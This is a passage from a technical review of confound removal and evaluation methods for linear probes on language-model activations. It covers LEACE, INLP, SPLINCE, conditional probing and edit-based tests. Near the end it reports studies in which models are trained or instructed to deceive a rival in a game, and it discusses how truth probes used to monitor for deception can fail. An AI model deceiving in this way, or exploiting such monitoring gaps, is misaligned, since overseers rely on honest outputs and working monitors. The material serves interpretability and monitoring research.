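| Linear classifier for the tube, within a diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
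| Linear or nonlinear classifier for the tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Before removal, the probe detected treated cases more easily than untreated ones. After LEACE, it detected them much less easily because a tube now lowered its score, so the penalty from the example also occurs in real activations. The performance of a nonlinear pneumothorax probe fell only slightly, from 0.918 to 0.897, so the activations still contained information about the disease, but in a form that a linear probe could not use well.

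Among images with the same diagnosis, tubes could still be detected from the edited representations with an AUROC of 0.771. The usual checks missed this leakage. Across all images, a classifier for tubes had an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give, so a researcher could have concluded that the representations revealed only the diagnosis.

He and colleagues also give a way to estimate the loss in performance before removing anything. Suppose the share of positive examples differs by a between the confound's two groups. For truth and plausibility, a is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the target classes are d apart within each group, guardedness changes the gap to (1 − a)d for pairs that follow the association and (1 + a)d for pairs that go against it. With d = 2, this gives the gaps of 0.4 and 3.6 in the example. The gaps can be converted to AUROC by assuming that scores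 are normally distributed with equal variance. On CelebA, the resulting estimates of the loss from these comparisons were off by about 0.003 on average. On the radiographs, the estimated loss was 0.146 and the actual loss was 0.128, because LEACE only partly equalised the groups for new patients.

Subtraction hid the tube less well than LEACE did. He and colleagues subtracted the average difference between images with and without a tube. In all three models they tested, a neural network then detected the tube with a higher within-class AUROC than it had on the original representations. The AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 in RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 in BiomedCLIP. The example suggests why. Among true statements, the first activation is unrelated to plausibility before subtraction. Subtraction uses each statement's own value of Z and turns the activation into T − 0.8Z, which differs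 by 1.6 between plausible and implausible statements. Error in estimating the average difference may also have contributed, since subtraction shifts the two groups apart by the whole error in new data.

### Removing the confound within each target class

He et al. address this by deleting only the part of the covariance between the activations and Z that exists at fixed T. Their method, task-conditional LEACE, changes one step of LEACE. It computes the covariance separately for the positive and negative examples of the target, which gives two directions, c₁ and c₀. After the usual whitening, it deletes the directions corresponding to these two instead of the one corresponding to the overall covariance.

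Fitting the projection requires labels for both T and Z, but applying it to new examples doesn't. *MANCE* points out that researchers erasing a concept usually don't know which other concepts the removal might damage. A probing study is an easier case because the researcher already has labels for the concept to protect.

In the example, c₁ and c₀ are both (0, 0.36), so the method deletes the direction of the second activation. Because of the whitening, it replaces that activation with 0.8T, the best linear prediction of plausibility from truth. Every linear score is now a multiple of T, apart from noise, and the gap between the class means can return to 2 without any penalty for plausibility.

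On the radiographs, the within-class version reduced the pneumothorax probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. It also did better than LEACE on images without tubes, so the improvement did not come only from the probe still using its shortcut. On CelebA, for the most strongly associated pairs, it removed about two thirds of the loss that came from comparisons across groups. For the most weakly associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement was small and not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

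Within-class removal gives up overall guardedness. The edited representation still encodes T, and T predicts Z, so a classifier can still predict Z, with 90% accuracy in the example. A researcher who checks the removal by training a new confound classifier on the whole dataset would conclude that it had failed. On the radiographs, this check would have made within-class removal look leakier than LEACE, at 0.857 against 0.804, although the two left almost the same leakage within a diagnosis.

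This drawback matters little in a probing study, because the removal still protects against the error that residualising is meant to prevent. Suppose the confound, plausibility, has two values, and the representation is related to the target, truth, only through plausibility. True and false statements differ in their mean representation only because different shares of them are plausible, so the difference lies along the line between the plausible and implausible means. Within each class, the plausible and implausible means differ along the same line. Deleting that direction makes the means of true and false statements equal, so a linear probe gains nothing from the representation. Therefore, if a linear probe succeeds after an accurate within-class removal, the representation contains information about the target beyond the confound.

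Within-class removal is harder to estimate accurately than overall removal, because it depends on the rarest combination of labels. Only 170 of the radiographs showed a tube without a pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available to fit each removal, for 768 activations. This explains why the linear classifier for the tube scored slightly higher after within-class removal than after LEACE. He and colleagues eliminated most of the estimation error by fitting both removals on the test images. The linear classifier's AUROCs for the two diagnoses were then 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after within-class removal. Both methods still leave nonlinear traces of the tube.

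Ravfogel and colleagues used this idea before this implementation existed. In some of their experiments with INLP, they trained each round's classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen class of the target. The probe from which Klein erased gender also used differences within classes, which may be why it lost so little accuracy.

Within-class removal can still damage the target if the network encodes the two properties along similar directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested their version on tweets, with sentiment as the target and dialect as the confound. When each dialect made up half of both sentiment classes, removal lowered sentiment accuracy from 0.76 to 0.75. When African American English made up 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, removal lowered it from 0.84 to 0.67. Eight points of that drop may be a fair correction, because the correlation had raised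 accuracy from 0.76 to 0.84. The rest is probably lost information about sentiment. They had trained the edited layer on the unbalanced tweets, which may have mixed sentiment and dialect together, and INLP also deletes more than it needs to.

Klein found a similar alignment in restaurant reviews, where the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the confound their opinion of the food. The two directions had a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83, where 1 means identical. Yet choosing a probe with the within-class removal lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 on average, so a probe can often detect the target along other directions.

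### Why the drop in accuracy does not measure the confound's share

The fall in a probe's accuracy after removal can overstate or understate the confound's contribution, although researchers often treat the two as equal. In the example, with a noise level of 0.5, a probe that uses only truth falls from 0.998 to 0.73. With almost no noise, a probe that scores T + 0.8Z relies heavily on plausibility, but the T − 0.8Z that replaces it after removal has the same AUROC of 1.

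The same problem appears in real data from the radiographs. Removing the same confound from the same representations lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.176 with LEACE and by 0.042 with the within-class version. At most one of these drops could be the tube's contribution to the AUROC, and neither measures how much the original probe relied on tubes. There is good evidence that it did to some extent, because its score had an AUROC of 0.909 for distinguishing images with tubes from those without, while the true diagnosis would have achieved 0.886.

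Another problem with INLP is that the classifier it trains to predict the confound may rely on the target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the confound has its own activations that predict it perfectly, so that the target's activations cannot improve accuracy. It happens because of how training selects among solutions that make no errors. A support vector machine finds the solution with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, and logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training continues long enough.

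For example, suppose the first activation is T and the second encodes plausibility with varying strength, as 1 or −1 for borderline statements and 3 or −3 for clear-cut ones. Suppose also that truth and plausibility agree for all borderline statements. The table shows the plausible statements, and the implausible ones are their mirror images.

| Plausible statement | X | Distance from boundary, weights (0, 1) | Distance from boundary, weights (1, 1) | First activation after deleting (1, 1) |
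|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, true | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Clear-cut, true | (1, 3) | 3 | 2.83 | −1 |
| Clear-cut, false | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 | −2 |

A classifier with weights (0, 1) uses only the second activation, plausibility, and makes no mistakes, but its margin is 1. Weights of (1, 1) raise the margin to 1.41, the highest possible value, because the first activation, truth, helps with the borderline cases. The classifier is trained to maximize the margin, so it weights truth and plausibility equally. When INLP removes this direction, the first activation becomes half of truth minus plausibility, and a probe that predicted truth from it now classifies the clear-cut true statement as false.

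Further rounds make the damage worse. If X = (T, Z) and the first classifier happens to use only Z, INLP deletes only Z, which is the ideal outcome. But T still predicts plausibility with 90% accuracy, so the stopping rule has not been met. The next round deletes T, leaving only noise.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that had no reason to use the confound, because each was trained on examples with a single value of it. They kept each classifier fixed while INLP edited its input. In one dataset, the target was whether one sentence contradicts another, and the confound was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing negation should have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but accuracy fell to the level of random guessing at every nonzero correlation. On two collections of tweets, it fell below 60%. In a synthetic dataset, stronger correlations made accuracy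 fall sooner.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic dataset, the target was whether a sentence contained a number word, the confound was the sentence's length, and the two labels agreed in 80% of cases. Kumar and colleagues looked at the round in which accuracy began to fall. Changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal, so INLP had made a previously clean classifier depend on the confound.

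A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all of these classifiers relied on the confound. The collapse is this large partly because INLP deletes many directions and partly because the classifiers cannot adapt to the edited input. Probing studies retrain the probe after the edit, which should recover some of the accuracy. But this cannot restore a deleted direction, and mean projection and LEACE also delete one that contains part of the target.

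### Preserving the target's covariance

SPLINCE takes a more direct approach to protecting the target. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for the projection P that changes the representation least while satisfying two conditions:

P Cov(X, Z) = 0 and P Cov(X, T) = Cov(X, T).

The removal must satisfy two constraints. It must make the confound linearly guarded, as LEACE does, and it must exactly preserve the covariance between the representations and the target. A solution exists unless this covariance points in the same direction as the covariance between the representations and the confound.

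In the example, Cov(X, T) is (1, 0.8), and SPLINCE turns the first activation into (T − 0.8Z) / 0.36. This restores the original gap of 2 between the class means, but only by multiplying the score that LEACE leaves by 2.78. The noise and the penalty for plausibility grow by the same factor, so the AUROC is the same as with LEACE.

Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of the result for mean projection and LEACE. If a linear probe is retrained without a penalty and its training loss has a single best solution, it makes identical predictions after any two projections that delete the same directions. For such probes, how much linear information about the target is lost depends only on which directions are deleted. SPLINCE, LEACE and mean projection all delete the same directions when the confound has two values. He and colleagues confirmed this on the radiographs, where retrained linear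 classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

The choice of projection matters for probes with a penalty, because the penalty discourages the large weights needed to use a shrunken signal. Holstege and colleagues trained BERT to recognise biographies of professors, in data where being a professor and being male agreed in up to 90% of cases. They removed gender, retrained a penalised logistic regression, and tested it on biographies in which the two were unrelated. SPLINCE gave higher accuracy than the other methods when the correlation was strong, but the advantage vanished as they weakened the penalty. At 90% agreement, LEACE had kept 7% of the squared length of the target's covariance, and mean projection only 0.1%. By the theorem, an unpenalised probe would have done equally well after either method, so a seventyfold difference in this measure need not mean that any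 linear information was lost.

When the correlation was weaker, the choice of method made little difference, even with a penalty. On all 28 professions in the same collection, accuracy was 81.6% before gender was removed and 81.5% to 81.6% after removing it with each of the three methods and retraining the last layer.

Most published probes, including Di Cicco's probe for code correctness, use a penalty. Two researchers could therefore delete the same direction from the same activations and report different drops in accuracy only because they used different projections or penalties. If there are enough examples, repeating the analysis with a much weaker penalty would show how much of a drop comes from the rescaling.

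## Measuring what the target probe still takes from the confound

Some tests check for the confound in the residualised representation, while others measure how the target probe's score changes with the confound. Both are better indicators of the probe's reliance on the confound than the drop in accuracy after removal or the accuracy that remains, neither of which measures that reliance.

### A new classifier for the confound

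The usual check is to train a new classifier to predict the confound from the residualised representations, using separate examples to remove the confound, train the classifier and test it. *MANCE*, which edits representations in many small rounds, retrains its nonlinear classifier from scratch every eight rounds, because a new classifier can find traces of the confound that the old one misses.

When the target and the confound are correlated, the classifier that predicts the confound should be trained and tested separately within each target class. Otherwise it can beat chance using only information about the target. If a linear classifier stays at chance within a class, a linear target probe's average score in that class can depend very little on the confound.

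Nonlinear target probes need a harder test for the remaining confound. In an experiment reported in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, LEACE deleted one of 300 dimensions from representations of tweets. A new classifier still identified the dialect of 84.5% of tweets, compared with 88.0% before removal and 50% for guessing. Description length rose from 136 to 190, so dialect had become harder to learn even though accuracy barely fell. No single classifier can establish how much of the confound remains, so Simai and colleagues ran additional probes and a permutation test of HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence. The permutation test compares the measured dependence with the values obtained after randomly shuffling the confound labels. It needs no trained classifier, but its power depends on the kernel.

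A test that finds no leftover confound applies only to data like the data it was run on. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) used LEACE to remove information about a sentence's language from the representations of three models. A linear classifier was then clearly worse at recognising the languages used to fit LEACE, but it still recognised other languages with almost 100% accuracy. Similarly, a removal fitted on short prompts could fail on long ones.

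Testing whether a classifier can still recover the confound measures only what the representation contains, even when the result is reliable. The target probe may not use the confound information that the classifier finds. Klein left this test out of a large comparison of probes, arguing that whether linear information survives a projection depends mostly on whether the projection removed the difference between class means. The test's result therefore depends mostly on the removal and gives little information about what a probe's score measures.

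### What the confound predicts by itself

The confound-only baseline takes little compute because it needs no activations. As long as some of the baseline models can fit curves, as Di Cicco's could, their best score is an upper limit on what leftover confound information could contribute by itself. A probe that scores above that limit may still use the confound.

The limit covers only the property the researcher recorded. A probe for code correctness might detect how long the model's answer will be, which Merzouk and colleagues could partly predict from representations at the end of the prompt. A baseline that uses only prompt length would miss this, so a thorough one also includes answer length.

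### Three tests of the probe's score

In the earlier example, truth and plausibility agree for 90% of statements, and the noise in each activation has a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares three scores: one that uses only truth; T + 0.8Z, which a difference-of-means probe learns from the original activations; and T − 0.8Z, which is left after removal over the whole dataset.

| | T | T + 0.8Z | T − 0.8Z |
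|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for truth, all statements | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.73 |
| AUROC for plausibility, at fixed truth value | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| AUROC for truth where truth and plausibility agree | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| AUROC for truth where they disagree | 0.998 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Shift when an implausible statement becomes plausible | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The clean score and T + 0.8Z have almost the same AUROC, both over all statements and over those where truth and plausibility agree. They differ clearly in the other three rows.

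**Dependence at fixed target.** The researcher takes examples with the same target value and checks whether the probe's score predicts the confound. Klein's summary measure is

leak = average, over the target's two classes, of |AUROC of the score for Z − 0.5|.

The leak runs from 0 to 0.5, and both mixed scores in the table have a leak of 0.46. AUROC depends only on ranking, so with almost no noise even the score T + 0.01Z would have a leak of 0.5, although the confound hardly changes it. A leak can also have a harmless cause. For example, plausible true statements may be about more familiar subjects, and the network may represent their truth more clearly. For a numerical confound, a flexible regression of the score on Z within each class is better than AUROC because it also detects a score that is high at both extremes of Z.

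One test computes the AUROC for the target only on examples where target and confound disagree, which here are implausible true statements and plausible false ones. A score that relies on plausibility, such as T + 0.8Z, does badly on them. But Klein points out that a score of −Z, which contains no information about truth, would be perfect. This problem is especially serious after removal, because T − 0.8Z does better on these examples than the clean score does. Computing the AUROC on examples where target and confound agree as well solves it. A large gap between the two AUROCs shows that the score mixes target and confound, and the sign of the gap shows whether the confound raises or lowers the probe's score.

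A researcher can rewrite each text so that the confound Z changes and the target T does not, run the network on both versions and compare the probe's scores. Klein divides the average change by the gap in score between the target's two classes, measured on data in which target and confound are uncorrelated. A result of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means that changing the confound moves the score as far as changing the target would. Because opposite shifts can cancel, Klein also averages their absolute sizes and compares this average with the one from placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. If the confound was removed by projection, the researcher applies the same projection to both versions, but if it was removed by subtraction, the amount subtracted from the edited text must be based on its new value of Z.

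Editing a text to change only the confound gives the most direct evidence of what the probe still takes from it. This advantage disappears if the edit changes anything else, so the quality of the edits matters as much as the measurement.

### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivity

Klein applied these tests to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings. In restaurant reviews, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the confound was their opinion of the food. In biographies, the target was surgeon or nurse and the confound was gender. The other two settings used Amazon product reviews, with negative sentiment as the target. The confound was the presence of negation words in one and of first-person words such as "I" and "my" in the other.

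For each setting, Klein averaged each text's activations at seven layers and trained 70 ordinary probes using differences of class means, logistic regression with various penalties, and partial least squares, which builds a probe from a few directions that vary with the target. Klein trained another 35 logistic regressions after using a projection to remove the average differences between confound groups within each target class. Each training sample had 2,000 texts. In the samples where the target and confound were most correlated, 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones had the confound.

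People had already written edits for the restaurant reviews. The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote the other edits, for example by swapping pronouns and first names in a biography. Two language models then judged each pair of original and edited texts without being told which was which. Klein kept only the pairs that both models accepted, between 41% and 93% of them depending on the setting.

The table shows the shift these edits caused in Qwen2.5-7B. The second column covers ordinary probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

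| Target and confound | Equally accurate probes | Logistic probe | After removal | Uncorrelated training data, no removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Profession, gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

Rewriting only a review's comments about the food moved some "service" scores more than four fifths of the way to the opposite class. In the biographies, 65 of the 70 ordinary probes were equivalent to the best in AUROC, yet their sensitivity to gender varied more than fourfold. Higher accuracy did not reliably go with lower sensitivity, and the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models.

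Removal cut the sensitivity to gender and to first-person words by more than half, and AUROC was equivalent in both cases. The results for Gemma were similar: sensitivity fell from 0.24 to 0.07 for gender and from 0.10 to 0.04 for first-person words. Klein doesn't identify the source of the remaining sensitivity. Estimation error probably contributes, because each sample had only about 100 texts for each of the two rare combinations of target and confound.

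In the Amazon reviews, first-person words are about equally common in positive and negative reviews, while negation is more than twice as common in negative ones. If probes picked up this natural association, they should depend more on negation. But Klein chose training samples in which first-person words went with negative sentiment, and the probes depended more on those words. So a correlation in the training sample is enough to make a probe sensitive to a confound, however the confound and the label are associated elsewhere.

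Removing that correlation from the training data eliminated most of the systematic shift, though less so for the restaurant reviews. For Qwen, the typical net shift was only 0.07, but the typical absolute shift was 0.25, so edits still moved individual scores in both directions. Placebo edits produced an absolute shift of 0.06, but they were smaller than the human rewrites.

Klein also tried using the tests to choose a probe. Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC on disagreeing examples, from a pool that included the probes trained after removal, reduced sensitivity in every setting for both models. For Qwen, the average shift fell from 0.69 to 0.34 in the restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.03 in the biographies. This method needs confound labels but no edited texts. Choosing by the leak measure was less reliable, and among the ordinary probes it slightly raised sensitivity to negation.

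Two other language models judged that 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text. Replacing "not good" with "bad", for example, can make a review harsher. Such flaws probably explain why negation edits moved scores by 0.07 to 0.09 in absolute terms whether or not the training data were correlated, compared with 0.03 for placebos. A small shift may therefore come from a flawed edit. The large differences between probes are more reliable because all the probes received the same edits.

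Klein tested only linear probes and only confounds chosen in advance. In an additional experiment on online comments, the confound was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate toxicity probes tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned these groups above toxic comments that did not. This result does not depend on the edits, most of which the judges rejected in this setting.

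### Giving the confound to the probe

Conditional probing avoids removal altogether. The researcher gives the confound to the probe and measures how much the representation adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define the result as

gain = Perf([Z; X]) − Perf([Z; 0]).

Perf is a probe's performance on held-out data, [Z; X] is the confound's value joined to the representation, and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces the representation. If performance is the negative of the log loss, the gain estimates the information about the target that this type of probe can extract from X beyond what it can extract from Z.

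The more common comparison, Perf(X) − Perf(Z), can be misleading. Suppose a representation encodes a word's part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on the representation would do worse than one trained only on the word. The difference would be negative, but the conditional gain would be positive because the representation contains information that the word does not.

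Hewitt and colleagues used word identity as the baseline, taken from the input layer of two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. In ELMo, the usual comparison gave 0.20 bits of information about broad part of speech in the first layer after the input and 0.16 in the second. Conditioning on the baseline gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from losing information already available from word identity. In RoBERTa's later layers, the only part-of-speech information that faded was the portion already available at the input. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

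Conditional probing agrees with subtraction for plain least squares. On the data used for fitting, its gain in R² equals the share of variance that a probe explains after subtraction, which is 75% for the eight statements about Paris.

Conditional probing has clearer advantages outside that case. It leaves X unchanged, so it can't delete the wrong direction or add information about the confound. It also suits nonlinear probes, because a neural network that already receives Z as input gains nothing by reconstructing it from a nonlinear encoding.

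A linear probe can still produce a false gain. In the earlier example, a model fails on short and long prompts, and its activations X are Z and Z², where Z is prompt length. A linear probe given only Z cannot predict the failures, while one that also receives X predicts them perfectly, so the gain is as large as possible even though X contains only length. Supplying length as a set of bins, or adding the prediction of a flexible length-only model, fixes this. A noisy label for the confound causes a similar problem. If Z is one person's rating of plausibility, the representation may encode plausibility more accurately than the rating, and the resulting improvement would count as a gain.

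Like a newly trained confound classifier, the gain measures a property of the representation rather than of the target probe, so it can be large even when a probe trained on X alone still puts much of its weight on the confound.

### Floors and ceilings

A gain of 0.3 may be most of what was possible or very little of it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places a probe's R² between two reference points. The floor is the best R² that a chosen set of simple inputs can achieve, and the ceiling is the best that the full input can achieve. The space between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is

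U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the simple input is the confound, the floor is the confound-only baseline.

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies well, the network has to infer how much their true effects differ. The probe's target was the total weight of the evidence, and the floor used only the measurement error that each study reported. Garg then changed the data so that measurement error dominated:

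| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom | 78% | 82% |

The network recovered about the same share of the available information from the changed data, but there was less to recover. R² therefore fell, as did the conditional gain, which went from 0.58 to 0.31 with linear probes. Both drops could be mistaken for a failure of the representation. The same problem arises when comparing a probe across datasets or subject areas, because the confound's predictive power often differs between them.

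Garg computed the floor from the text itself for four published results on language models. For three of them, the simple inputs were short sequences of letters or words, which can reveal many surface confounds at once.

- From the spelling of place names alone, a model predicted locations around the world with an R² of 0.61. Probes on Llama-2 reached 0.88 and 0.91, well above this. For places in New York City the floor was 0.33, and the probes' 0.22 and 0.36 did not clearly exceed it.
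- Wording alone identified true statements of the "larger than" kind with 99% accuracy. A wording model trained on such number comparisons was at chance on Spanish translations, where the truth probes of Garg's comparison reached 97%.
- Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social class had accuracies of 94% to 98%, and wording alone reached 92% to 98%.

The remaining case was a network trained on the board game Othello. A model with information about who had placed each disc, but not about which discs had flipped, identified the state of a square 80% of the time. A linear probe for black, white or empty was correct 74% of the time. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" or "empty", a linear probe reached 99%, compared with a baseline of 81%.

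A probe at the floor may still be reading a real internal representation, but its accuracy can't show that. The share of headroom is only approximate for language models. Garg could estimate the ceiling only for Othello, where the moves determine the board, and set it to 1 elsewhere, which understates the share. A better text model could raise the floor and lower the share. For Di Cicco's coding tasks, a classifier trained on the wording of the problems would set a stricter floor than prompt length does, because the wording may also reveal a problem's difficulty.

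### Training data in which the two come apart

Klein's results suggest changing the training data before any removal, so that the confound no longer predicts the target. Two studies of truth probes from September 2026 show what this can achieve.

von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which truth went against likelihood, against the belief of a character that the model was playing, or against compliance with an instruction. In the compliance test, the model had to give a sum in square brackets. The right answer came in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of nine earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to prefer the obedient answer to the true one. The ninth reached 0.956, but it scored 0.000 on the test of the character's belief, where it ranked the true answers below the false ones.

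Their own probe is an ordinary logistic regression with different training data. A third of the data consists of questions like "Does oxygen have the symbol O?" that follow an instruction to always answer "No". The training set includes both answers, labelled by whether they are factually correct. The model assigns more than 99% probability to the wrong but obedient answer, so in these examples the correct answer is both unlikely and disobedient.

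The resulting probe scored 1.000 on all three tests. In a comparison using the same two subject areas, the probe scored 0.105 on compliance without the new questions and 1.000 with them. Adding the questions also raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975 on a broader test, in which true and false answers both followed a prompt telling the model to play someone like a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

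A probe can pass tests for known confounds and still be affected by others. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that relies on asking the model "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three tests, but only 0.171 on the role-playing answers. Some other property must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues had no test for that property.

The second study, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), examines the extreme case, in which the confound equals the target throughout the training data. It uses a game in which a model learns a secret bit and should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the truth and the answer the game prescribes are identical, so a probe trained on those trials with truth labels is the same as one trained with prescribed-answer labels. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of A for truth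 has an AUROC of 1 − A for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it deceived the rival every time. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The probes trained on both could not have scored 1.000 by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role, because no weighted sum of those two gives the truth for both allies and rivals.

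Residualising would not have fixed the probe trained on ally trials. The prescribed answer and the truth have the same labels on those trials, so removing the prescribed answer would also remove the truth. Separating the two requires examples in which their labels differ.

Validation on more ally trials doesn't help either. Jayabahu fitted two probes to Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to deceive rather than trained to, using a different wording of the instructions for each probe. Both probes were perfect on ally trials with the first wording, but on rival trials with that wording, their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

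The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, so Jayabahu's experiment does not isolate the benefit of separating the labels. The secret bit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, although Gemma deceived less reliably in that version. The main practical difficulty is that the method requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a new model may not have.

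### An order of tests for a length confound

To find out whether a probe for code correctness relies on length, it makes sense to start with checks that can end the investigation early or show that the data are inadequate, and to leave the edits until last because they take the most work.

1. Count the short and long prompts among the solved and unsolved tasks. If solved tasks are nearly all short and unsolved ones nearly all long, collect more of the missing combinations first.
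2. Train flexible models to predict success from prompt length and answer length alone. If none beats chance on a large test set, leftover length information cannot explain the probe's accuracy by itself.
3. Add the activations to the best length-only model and measure the gain on held-out tasks. Without a gain, there is little evidence that the activations contain anything about success beyond length.
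4. Train one probe on a sample in which length and success are uncorrelated, and another after removing length. Fit the removal on the training data only. If a nonlinear probe follows subtraction, run the shuffled-feature test as well.
5. Try to predict length from the residualised activations with new linear and nonlinear models, separately for solved and unsolved tasks.
6. Plot each probe's score against length, again separately for solved and unsolved tasks. Then compare two AUROCs: short solved tasks against long unsolved ones, and long solved tasks against short unsolved ones.
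7. Lengthen some prompts with neutral sentences and shorten others without dropping any requirements. Have the model attempt every edited task again, because the edit may change whether it succeeds, and keep the pairs with the same outcome. Compare the shift in the probe's score with the shift from synonym edits that leave length unchanged. If several kinds of padding move the score in the same direction by clearly more than the synonyms do, the probe still responds to length, even if the new models in step 5 failed to find it.
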